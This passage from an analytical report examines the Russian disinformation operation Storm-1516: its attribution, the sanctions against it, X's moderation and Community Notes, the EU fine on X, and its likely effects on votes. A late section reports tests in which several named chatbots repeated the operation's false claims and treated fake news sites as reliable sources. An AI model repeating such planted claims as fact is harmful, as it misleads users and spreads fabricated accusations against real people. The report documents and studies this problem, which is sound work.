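Calling Storm-1516 "GRU-run" implies that the GRU paid for it, coordinated with it and commanded it. The receipts and the Post's documents support the claim that the GRU paid for Dougan's early work. The Bernays messages offer some support for coordination. Proving command would require evidence that GRU officers chose the targets, approved the stories or could stop them. Khoroshenky's request in May 2022 comes closest, but it concerned two links on a Telegram channel and came more than a year before Storm-1516's first known story.

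The hacked data also contain a November 2024 message to Dougan from a contact saved as "Vlad FSB". The Insider identified him as Vladislav Yevsyukov, an employee of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. He wrote that they could propose working on other countries, naming Germany, France, Poland and Britain. He added that Germany would soon vote and that it was possible to "help pro-Russian forces".

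Storm-1516's operators began registering their German sites on 19 November, which fits the message. However, Faktenfackel reports that CORRECTIV found no concrete evidence that Dougan was involved in the German campaign, and none of the sites listed in his program was in German. He denies taking part. CORRECTIV still thinks the campaign has features typical of his work, and the German government attributed it to the Center.

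The FSB contact suggested work they could offer to somebody, which sounds more like a pitch for a contract than an order. If the message is genuine, Dougan was dealing with people from at least two intelligence services, and some campaign ideas may have come from people lower in the operation.

The distribution network seems to have had other clients. gnidaproject found campaigns promoting messages associated with Rostec, a Russian state arms conglomerate, and Rybar, a media project that Rostec funds, according to the US State Department. These campaigns clearly overlapped with Storm-1516's network. But many of the accounts accept paid work, so Rostec or Rybar could have hired the same influencers without influencing Storm-1516's stories.

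Several state bodies may also share responsibility for one operation. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) lists Foreign Ministry officials and Security Council staff among the people behind the network's European campaign. A similar arrangement for Storm-1516 would explain why its reports circulated in the Presidential Administration while a reported GRU officer paid one of its contractors. The public evidence fits this explanation at least as well as exclusive control by Unit 29155.

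Governments may have stronger evidence that they cannot publish. Germany and the United States have both accused the GRU, but allies share intelligence, so their accusations may rely on some of the same material. Ukrainian officials know the operation well, but they have an interest in blaming the Russian state as directly as possible, because their country is at war with Russia and is Storm-1516's main target.

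Russia denies responsibility. Its ambassador to Germany rejected the accusations eleven months before the hack, so he was not responding to the receipts. The hacked material is weaker evidence because whoever took it could choose what to release. The files missing from the Dougan data could contain direct orders from the GRU, or records of payments from somebody else.

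## Sanctions and action by social media platforms

The United States, the European Union and Britain have all imposed sanctions on people and organisations connected with Storm-1516. The sanctions freeze the assets of those listed and forbid others to do business with them, so they affect the operation mainly where it needs money or services from outside Russia. They do not remove posts or close websites. Social media companies can act on the posts, and X matters most because the stories circulate mainly there.

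### The sanctions in order

The US Treasury acted first, on 31 December 2024, eight weeks after the presidential election. In *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, it accused the Center for Geopolitical Expertise of directing and subsidising deepfakes about the candidates. It said the Center's head, Valery Korovin, had coordinated the GRU's payments to his staff and to helpers in the United States. Some of the money helped pay the rent on the apartment that housed the Center's AI server.

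The Treasury also said the Center had manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate. It named neither the candidate nor the video, but the description fits the false abuse story about Tim Walz. If it meant that video, the word "manipulated" supports the experts who thought the accuser was a deepfake, not just an impersonator.

The American sanctions block any property of the Center or Korovin that is in the United States or held by Americans. They also forbid Americans to give either of them money, goods or services, or to accept any from them. The Treasury did not name John Mark Dougan, the American citizen who runs CopyCop, but the sanctions apply to Americans wherever they live. His work as an "adviser" to the Center would therefore violate the sanctions unless he had a licence.

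The EU followed on 15 July 2025, when the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1443* (2025) imposed sanctions on the Center, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, the BRICS Journalist Association and Simeon Boikov, the broadcaster who paid for the false Georgia video. The EU could sanction Boikov for interfering in an American election because its rules also cover threats to countries outside the Union. The measures freeze the EU assets of those sanctioned and forbid anyone to provide them with funds, directly or indirectly, according to *Russian hybrid threats* (2025), a statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Sanctioned individuals also may not enter or travel through the EU.

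Britain sanctioned the Center and its founder, Alexander Dugin, on 9 December 2025. The sanctions freeze their assets and bar British firms from setting up or managing trusts for them (UK government, 2025). The Center had coordinated support for Storm-1516, according to the UK government's *UK action against Russian foreign information warfare*.

Six days later the EU sanctioned Dougan himself. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025) links him to CopyCop, Storm-1516, the Center and the GRU.

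Most of the 2026 listings concerned other Russian operations. In May Britain added 56 names, 49 of them employees of the Social Design Agency, the company behind Doppelganger. In July it sanctioned three senior GRU figures for directing cyber and "hybrid threat" operations. The UK government's announcement, *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, mentions the cyber division of Unit 29155 but not Storm-1516. On 16 November the EU added 31 names, including Chay Bowes, the Irish RT correspondent who had shared false stories about Moldova (Martin, 2026, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor*).

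| Date | Imposed by | Listed | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | United States | Center for Geopolitical Expertise, Valery Korovin | Making and spreading deepfakes and false stories for the GRU |
| 15 July 2025 | EU | Center for Geopolitical Expertise | Disinformation campaigns, with GRU money |
| 15 July 2025 | EU | Foundation to Battle Injustice, BRICS Journalist Association | Spreading Storm-1516's stories |
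| 15 July 2025 | EU | Simeon Boikov | Paying an influencer to post a Storm-1516 video |
| 9 December 2025 | Britain | Center for Geopolitical Expertise, Alexander Dugin | Funding and directing influence networks (the Center); supporting the invasion of Ukraine (Dugin) |
| 15 December 2025 | EU | John Mark Dougan | Running CopyCop and supporting Storm-1516 |
| 16 November 2026 | EU | Chay Bowes | Amplifying Storm-1516 |

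The EU's wording is more cautious than the Treasury's. The Treasury stated as fact that the GRU had paid the Center. The Council wrote that the Center was "alleged" to have worked closely with the GRU, and that Dougan was "publicly accused" of taking part in Russian operations. Both EU entries still conclude that the listed party "is responsible" for, or supports, Russian government actions. The Council may have had evidence it could not publish, but its two decisions mostly repeat other people's accusations. British officials warned that some of their analysis used open sources, and that other information might contradict it.

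### Whether the sanctions had any effect

No published evidence shows that sanctions reduced Storm-1516's output. Bloomberg found that the operators produced stories twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, although the EU and Britain had imposed most of their sanctions in between. In the summer of 2026, DFRLab found the operation targeting the Baltic states. Russia has also decorated Dougan.

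The increase doesn't prove that the sanctions failed completely, because Hungary and Armenia were about to vote and the operators might have produced even more without sanctions. But the operation is not very vulnerable to asset freezes or travel bans. Dougan lives in Russia and has worked on a small budget, and Boikov was already confined to a consulate in Sydney when the EU banned him from entering.

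Sanctions have affected at least one other part of Russia's propaganda effort. Euromore and Golos, two supposedly independent news outlets that reportedly received Russian state money, stopped their regular operations after Britain sanctioned them in December 2025. By May 2026 Britain was sanctioning two new websites, Euroview and Govorit, as their successors. Losing a name and its readers would harm Storm-1516 much less than it harms an outlet that has spent years building an audience, because many of Storm-1516's websites exist to carry a single story.

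The operation is more vulnerable to sanctions where it pays people abroad, because an American who knowingly takes money from the Center breaks the law and so might hesitate. Sanctions don't deter influencers who don't know whose money they are taking, and intermediaries let them avoid finding out. The man who posted the Georgia video dealt with Boikov, and said he knew nothing of Boikov's work for Russian state media.

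Sanctions could also reach the businesses that keep fake sites online, which freezing Dougan's assets cannot do. In November 2025 Britain sanctioned AEZA Group, which had provided hosting for the Social Design Agency's campaigns. Martin pointed out that the EU's rules on destabilising activities allow it to ban transactions involving servers and network equipment.

### Johnny Midnight and other amplifiers on X

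X has dealt with Storm-1516 inconsistently. The account "Johnny Midnight", for example, has published nearly a third of the stories that Bloomberg identified, but it has had a blue checkmark since February 2024. The checkmark means that the owner pays X and that X shows the account's posts to more people.

The account was the operation's most productive amplifier. X banned it after an inquiry from Bloomberg and restored it a week later without explanation, Meduza reported.

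While Bloomberg was investigating, X removed about 20 other accounts that often spread the stories, according to Big Take. That is a small number for this operation, since researchers had listed 40 accounts that repeatedly shared its stories, or the Foundation's, about Moldova alone.

A much larger removal came in October 2026, when X suspended 13,000 accounts over alleged foreign influence ahead of the American midterms (Dominican Republic Post, *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms*, 2026). X linked the accounts to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, 2026). It is not clear whether any belonged to Storm-1516. The suspensions missed three large accounts that had spread the operation's stories before and that, within a week, were sharing the false accusation against James Talarico.

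Mass suspensions work best against fake accounts created in bulk. Storm-1516 uses such accounts, but it depends more on a few dozen amplifiers with real followers, and to remove one of them, a platform must judge that person's conduct.

### How Community Notes decides what to show

X relies heavily on Community Notes to correct false posts. Bloomberg found notes on fewer than 20 percent of the nearly 200 posts it had identified. This figure does not show how many of the other posts had a note that X never displayed, or how many people saw a post before its note appeared.

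Volunteers write the notes, and other volunteers rate them as helpful or not. X does not simply count the votes, because the larger political camp would then win every time. It looks for notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. The core of its published method is a formula that predicts how a given user will rate a given note:

predicted rating = average rating + user's generosity + note's helpfulness + (user's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

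The program estimates every term from past ratings, and users don't declare a party. If two groups of users regularly rate notes in opposite ways, the program places them at opposite ends of a scale that runs from negative to positive numbers. It places notes on the same scale. The last term is positive when a user and a note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

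If a note corrects a false story about Volodymyr Zelensky and only his supporters rate it helpful, the program can attribute those ratings to the viewpoint term, so the note's own helpfulness score stays low. The score rises if his critics also rate the note helpful, because shared viewpoint can't explain that pattern. X generally doesn't show a note to ordinary users until its score reaches about 0.4, even if the note is accurate.

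This protects X's users from notes that one side uses to attack the other. But a correction also needs approval from some of the people the fabrication was designed to please, and they may be reluctant to give it. The video of ballots being torn up in Bucks County was an unusually favourable case for correction, because local Republicans and Democrats both called it fake.

Notes are also slow to appear, because somebody has to notice the post, find a reliable source and write the note, and then enough people from both sides have to rate it. One of the Talarico videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, so even a note that appeared the next day would have missed most of that audience.

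### The Digital Services Act and the €120 million fine

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. At least once a year, these companies must assess whether their services create serious risks, including to public debate and elections. They must consider deliberate manipulation, such as the use of fake accounts, and the effects of their own recommendation systems. The act does not forbid false statements about politicians.

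The companies must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks they find, and pay for an independent audit. They might label deepfakes, strengthen their moderation or change how they recommend posts. The European Commission's 2024 election guidelines, which are not binding, also recommend dedicated staff and a plan for incidents during a campaign. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

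On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the law. The penalty was not for Storm-1516, or for any false post. The Commission gave three reasons:

- The blue checkmark misled users, because anyone could buy one without X properly verifying who they were.
- X's public archive of advertisements lacked important information and was hard to use.
- X put unjustified obstacles in the way of researchers who wanted access to public data.

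All three faults are relevant to operations like Storm-1516. A reader could think Johnny Midnight's checkmark meant that X had confirmed the owner's identity, and researchers need data from X to trace a story to its first post. However, correcting the faults would not require X to remove any Storm-1516 videos.

The part of the case about false information is separate. When the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023, it said it would also examine illegal content and X's measures against manipulation, including the effectiveness of Community Notes. In January 2026 it extended the investigation to X's recommendation system. The investigation was still open when Big Take discussed it in May.

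### Other platforms, web hosts and AI companies

Other companies' known actions against Storm-1516 were mostly small and late, such as the removal of a Hungarian Facebook page whose advertisements had already run. Web hosts gave little help to journalists and researchers who contacted them about fake sites, although Moldova's government says foreign partners helped it neutralise one large network.

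AI companies have less control over the production of these stories than over what their own chatbots repeat. A company can close the account of someone who uses its online service to write propaganda, but not if the user runs the software on a private machine. According to the U.S. Treasury, the Center built its own server to avoid foreign hosting services that would have blocked its work.

### The free-speech objection

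Critics object that governments should not punish people for political speech, even when it is false. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, called the fine on X an attack on American technology platforms and the American people. Critics of the Digital Services Act also argue that its vague duties and large fines together encourage companies to remove lawful posts as a precaution.

This is a weak criticism of the fine, because none of the three grounds required X to remove an opinion. It is a stronger criticism of the wider duty to reduce risks to public debate, since people disagree about what harms a debate. The law's defenders reply that it regulates companies' systems, not individual posts, and that it lists threats to freedom of expression among the risks companies must assess. A platform that deleted every disputed claim about a candidate would also fail to meet its obligations.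 How well that safeguard works depends on how the Commission enforces it.

The objection is stronger against sanctions, because they can cut a person off from money without a criminal trial. The decision that listed Dougan also listed Jacques Baud, a former Swiss army colonel. The Council of the European Union accused Baud of acting as a mouthpiece for Russian propaganda and spreading conspiracy theories, such as the claim that Ukraine had arranged its own invasion. It did not accuse him of forging documents, hiding his identity or taking Russian money. Baud's listing therefore looks much more like a penalty for opinions than Dougan's does.

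A listed person can ask the EU's General Court to annul the listing, and the Council must then support its reasons with evidence. This gives some protection, but only after the asset freeze has begun.

Action against Storm-1516 is easier to justify because the operation deceives people about who is speaking. Its operators attribute invented statements to real people, publish under stolen bylines and pay for posts without disclosing it. A platform can ban these practices without deciding which political views are acceptable. This reasoning is harder to apply to people who amplify the stories. Several Americans who spread the false hit-and-run story about Kamala Harris may have believed it, so banning them could punish them for being fooled. The Johnny Midnight account is harder to judge because outsiders don't know who owns it or whether anyone pays for its posts.

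## Whether the fabrications changed opinions or votes

A fabricated story directly affects an election only if a platform displays it, that country's voters see it, some of them believe it, and some of those then vote differently or stay at home. View counts roughly indicate how often platforms displayed Storm-1516's stories. There is much less evidence about who saw or believed them, and no published study has measured how any of them changed votes. The best evidence on votes comes from an older Russian campaign and from the timing of changes in the polls.

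### How many voters saw the stories

The stories have had hundreds of millions of views, but most of the known views were of English-language posts on X. The best figure for exposure among voters comes from Hungary, where two Facebook advertisements reached nearly 100,000 people, about 1 percent of the population.

Fakes usually reach very few people unless a large account shares them. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) found that most of the synthetic images posted around that vote came from little-known accounts and had small audiences. Highly realistic fakes were rare but drew more engagement than most other political images. An expert quoted by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, which tracks foreign interference, made a similar point about Russian material, saying that most of it fails but that a false story about the American aid agency USAID reached millions because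 Elon Musk spread it. This helps explain why Storm-1516 pays influencers.

A large view total can also come from a small group of people. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked surveys of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their feeds during the eight months before the 2016 presidential election. One percent of the users, about 15 people, accounted for 70 percent of the exposures to the agency's posts. In the last month, users' feeds had an average of four such posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user had none. Strong Republicans, who were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway, had about nine times as many as Democrats or independents.

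Nobody has published similar data for Storm-1516. Its audience may be less concentrated, because it uses influencers with hundreds of thousands of followers. But most of these influencers have a clear political slant, so their followers probably include few undecided voters.

### What people believed

Surveys show that many people believe false claims of the kind Russia spreads, but the available surveys did not ask about stories known to come from Storm-1516. *One Third of Americans Believe Russian Disinformation, NewsGuard-YouGov Survey Finds* (Skibinski, 2025) reported that a third of 1,000 respondents believed at least one of three false claims that Russian media outlets had started or mainly spread.

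In June 2025, NewsGuard asked people about a false claim that two American senators had spent $800,000 of public money on hotels during a trip to Ukraine. Of those asked, 27 percent believed the claim and 57 percent were unsure. NewsGuard did not attribute it to Storm-1516, though the operation often fabricates stories about public money spent on luxury. The high percentage who were unsure suggests that many people had never heard the claim, so some of those who called it true may have been guessing.

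DisinfoWatch's *Canadian Vulnerability to Russian Narratives About Ukraine* (2024) came closer to linking belief to exposure. In a survey of 2,127 Canadians, 71 percent had heard at least one of several Kremlin narratives about the war. Of those who had heard that aid to Ukraine was being misappropriated, 70 percent believed it or were unsure. Counting unsure respondents together with believers makes the figure look more alarming. Accurate news about Ukraine could also have led people to suspect corruption, so the survey can't show that Russian stories caused the belief.

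An experiment can test cause and effect more directly. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, the fake Washington news site that ran the Cartier story. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who had exposed the site, co-wrote the paper. The team collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared those published before and after 20 September, when the site began using AI to rewrite other outlets' news.

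Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers used the site's busier months as the baseline, because output had fallen in the two months before the change and including those months would have exaggerated the increase. The articles also covered a wider mix of topics. Something else at the site could have changed at the same time, but text left over from the AI's instructions shows that the operators used the AI to rewrite articles and score them for importance.

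To test whether the extra output was less convincing, the researchers randomly chose ten articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine from each period. They analysed responses from 880 American adults, who rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and people found the site equally credible in both periods.

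The experiment shows that DC Weekly's propaganda could change readers' opinions, but not how many people outside the experiment read the site or how long the change lasted. The 20 articles were a sample of the site's war coverage, so the experiment didn't test the effect of its invented scandals. Reading that Ukraine is losing might change someone's view of the war more easily than a video of an unknown "intern" would change their view of Olena Zelenska.

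*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) had already found that an older model, GPT-3, could write persuasive propaganda. With human editing, its text was sometimes as persuasive as the foreign propagandists' originals. But Hanks reported in The Debrief that Josh Goldstein warned against assuming a campaign is effective just because it uses AI.

### Evidence on votes from 2016

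Eady and colleagues went furthest in testing whether Russian posts changed votes. They surveyed people in April 2016 and again just before the election, and asked them afterwards how they had voted. They then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had moved towards Trump.

The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and votes, views on issues or perceptions of how far apart the candidates were. Its model predicted that exposure had lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78, which is consistent with no effect.

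That estimate applies only to Twitter users, about 21 percent of American adults. If the effect was confined to them and they voted at the same rate as everyone else, a rise of 0.78 points among them, the top of the range, would mean about 0.16 points across the electorate. Even if all those votes came from Hillary Clinton, the gap between the candidates would have changed by only about a third of a point, compared with Trump's winning margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin.

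The study was observational, so people with more Russian posts in their feeds may have differed from others in ways that hid an effect. According to CJR, an American journalism review, *Esquire* writer Jack Holmes also argued that the study covered the wrong platform because the Russian campaign had focused on Facebook. Eady and colleagues acknowledged leaving out other platforms, images, videos and Russia's hacking. The omission of videos matters most for Storm-1516, since almost all its stories depend on a video.

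Joshua Tucker, who co-wrote the study, also limited his claim in *The Limited Room for Russian Troll Influence in 2016*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. He addressed only the interference's effect on the result, which he distinguished from the threat that any foreign interference poses to national security.

An earlier study of Twitter users also found no evidence that contact with the agency's accounts had substantially changed six measures of political attitudes and behaviour over a month, according to CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina. But its data came from late 2017, so it could not show what had happened before the election.

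Small effects can still matter in close elections. *Partisan preferences remain stable as decisive voters remain persuadable* (Ebanks, 2026) analysed six surveys of 16,060 registered American voters between 2020 and 2025. It found that a shrinking group of persuadable voters decides close contests, and that these voters care about substantially different issues from committed partisans. Storm-1516 mostly tells partisans what they already suspect, so its stories may not suit the voters who could change the result.

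A story could also affect the result by discouraging people from voting, as Lisa Kaplan of Alethea suggested about the Talarico videos. However, past elections show no clear link between voters' worries about elections and lower turnout, according to *Americans are confused and worried about elections. Will that impact turnout?* (Parks, 2026).

Election results alone can't settle the question, since Orbán might have lost by more without the fabrications.

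### Did the fabrications double the AfD's vote?

Bloomberg's Big Take podcast suggests that the fabrications may have helped the AfD. It acknowledges that a direct effect is hard to measure, but argues that disinformation probably moved some voters and points out that the party doubled its share of the vote. The AfD won 10.4 percent in the 2021 German federal election and 20.8 percent in February 2025.

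Almost all of the AfD's rise in the polls since 2021 came before Storm-1516 could have had any influence. The party was already polling at about 20 percent in August 2023, the month of the operation's first known story.

The party then lost some support. It was polling between about 16 and 19 percent by late July 2024, when the operators began attacking German politicians, and at a similar level when the governing coalition broke up that November. Its rise during the German campaign was therefore roughly two to five points, not ten.

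Even that smaller rise has more obvious explanations. The economy was weak and the outgoing government was unpopular. A deadly attack on a Christmas market in Magdeburg in December 2024 and a knife attack in Aschaffenburg in January 2025 made immigration and security central to the campaign. Musk also endorsed the AfD, and the party's own posts on X outnumbered the known posts linking to Storm-1516's German sites by more than ten to one.

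None of this rules out a small effect. Other Russian propaganda may also have helped the AfD over many years, but that would not show that Storm-1516 did.

### Zelensky's yachts in the debate on aid

A story can also influence politics through a few powerful people, even if most voters never see it. The best-known case is the false claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had used American aid money to buy two yachts for $75 million through two associates. It first appeared in late November 2023 on a YouTube channel with a handful of followers, and DC Weekly published it the next day. The BBC's *How pro-Russian 'yacht' propaganda influenced US debate over Ukraine aid* reported that, according to the yachts' brokers, both were still for sale.

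Congress was then debating further aid to Ukraine. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman, posted a link on X to an article containing the claim and called funding Ukraine a corrupt scheme. JD Vance, then a senator, asked on Steve Bannon's podcast whether Americans should accept cuts to their pensions "so that one of Zelensky's ministers can buy a bigger yacht".

Greene clearly helped spread the story, but it is less certain that Vance did. Meduza, summarising Bloomberg, wrote that he had repeated the claim, but Vance did not mention the purchase itself. He later said he had been talking about Ukrainian corruption in general, according to Spectrum News 13 (2024). His mention of a yacht a few weeks after the story appeared suggests that he had heard it, though yachts are also a common symbol of corrupt wealth.

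The strongest evidence that the fabricated story entered the debate comes from Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who supported military aid. After a closed meeting in December between senators and Zelensky about aid for Ukraine's defence, Tillis told CNN that corruption had come up because some people were saying the money would be spent on yachts. He said Zelensky had "disabused people of those notions".

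There is no sign that the story changed the outcome of the debate over Ukraine aid. Vance and Greene had already opposed the aid before the story appeared, and it gave them an argument for their position. Congress delayed the aid for months, but the main public dispute was over Republican demands for tougher border controls. Congress approved about $61 billion for Ukraine in April 2024, with Vance and Greene voting against.

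### Chatbots that repeat the stories

AI chatbots can repeat a false story to people who never saw the original posts. *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims* (Sadeghi, June 2024) reported that ten chatbots repeated false stories from John Mark Dougan's network in 32 percent of their answers. Some described his fake newspapers as reliable sources.

In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about Storm-1516's false claim that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The Decoder reported that six repeated it as fact: Mistral, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta AI and Perplexity. The Decoder also traced the claim to the Pravda network, which may only have republished it.

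The table includes three more tests, described in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, and NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

| Date | Chatbots | What NewsGuard tested | Result | Link to Storm-1516 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | ChatGPT-4, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat, Meta AI, Perplexity, Pi, You.com | 570 prompts about 19 false stories | 32% repeated them, some with a warning | Stories from Dougan's network |
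| March 2025 | Ten, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | Claims spread by the Pravda network | About a third repeated them | None, a different network |
| August 2025 | Ten, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity | False claims in current news | 35% repeated them | The claim about Grosu |
| April 2026 | Claude (free version) | 20 ordinary prompts about pro-Kremlin claims | 15% (three answers) repeated them | None identified |
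| July 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI | 30 questions about 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, with NPR | About three-quarters of answers debunked them | None identified |

The tests used different claims and scoring rules, so these figures do not form a trend. In June 2024, for example, a third of the prompts deliberately asked for disinformation. The error rate in NewsGuard's regular tests did rise from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent a year later. Over that year, the chatbots stopped refusing to answer and debunked more claims.

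In the July 2026 test, chatbots challenged false claims more often than ordinary search engines did, and the AI summaries above search results challenged them least often. A Google spokesperson told NPR that questions like the ones in the test are "rare". If so, few people get a false story this way, but those who do may have been trying to check it because they were suspicious.

Chatbots handle old fabrications better than new ones. By June 2024, journalists had been debunking the yacht story for months, and nearly all ten chatbots refuted it. But three AI products repeated the false accusation against James Talarico less than a day after it appeared.

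### Harm to the people in the stories

A fabrication can hurt its victims even if it changes no votes. A Hungarian pastor pressed charges over a false abuse story, and a former Senate intern and several French journalists had to deny things published in their names.

The known evidence is limited to individual cases like these. They show that victims have spent time and sometimes money defending themselves, but not how many lost work, received threats or left public life. View counts are also a poor guide to this harm, because a rumour that reaches only a pastor's congregation could hurt him more than one viewed a million times abroad.

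### Slow damage or an exaggerated threat?

People who take the operation most seriously worry less about its effect on any one election than about distrust building up over years. Big Take describes the operation's stories as "small doses of poison in the water supply". *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) calls the operation increasingly "prolific and harmful". The historian Timothy Snyder (2024) told a congressional committee that a lie about Zelensky was also meant to persuade Americans that "no one is righteous and nothing is worth defending".

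Sceptics think such warnings overstate the operators' influence. According to CJR, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, said that people had massively overestimated how much disinformation changes minds. He thought disinformation depended on demand as well as supply, because people look for material that confirms their views. Fieldwork in Moldova similarly found that Russian narratives succeeded where people already felt neglected.

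The sceptics have the better evidence on votes, but long-term damage to trust is harder to test. In *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Christoffersen (2026) analysed surveys of 1,003 and 1,059 American adults, taken during and after the 2024 election, and found that people who thought they had seen more AI-made campaign material had less confidence in elections.

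Fakes may have reduced people's confidence in elections, but people who already distrust elections may be quicker to suspect that a video is fake. News coverage about fakes could also have made people more suspicious and less confident. The surveys don't show which of these explanations apply, and their questions covered synthetic material from any source, most of which had nothing to do with Russia.

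Eady and colleagues suggested that the 2016 campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. If so, exaggerated warnings could cause some of the distrust that the operators want.

The operators also have reason to exaggerate their success to the people who pay them. In 2020 the journalist Joshua Yaffa argued that the Internet Research Agency's trolling was aimed as much at impressing its paymasters as at influencing votes. Leaked reports on Storm-1516's work contain boasts of success. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes one that credits 19 "project contractors" with spreading a false story about Zelensky buying a flat in the Burj Khalifa and drawing more than 10 million views. The leaked report doesn't identify the contractors, so outsiders cannot check the total. Like the leaked reports that gnidaproject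 examined, it also records a debunking, in this case by a Ukrainian government centre.

Companies that track disinformation also stand to gain from public concern about it. NewsGuard, for example, disclosed in its June 2024 chatbot test that it licenses its data to Microsoft. That is a reason to look at how NewsGuard counts, though it doesn't make its findings wrong.

A debunking may help the operators justify their budget, but it can also help people who later ask a chatbot about the story. According to NPR, Morgan Wack, who led the DC Weekly study, and other researchers found that chatbots' answers may improve greatly once a model's training data includes fact-checks.
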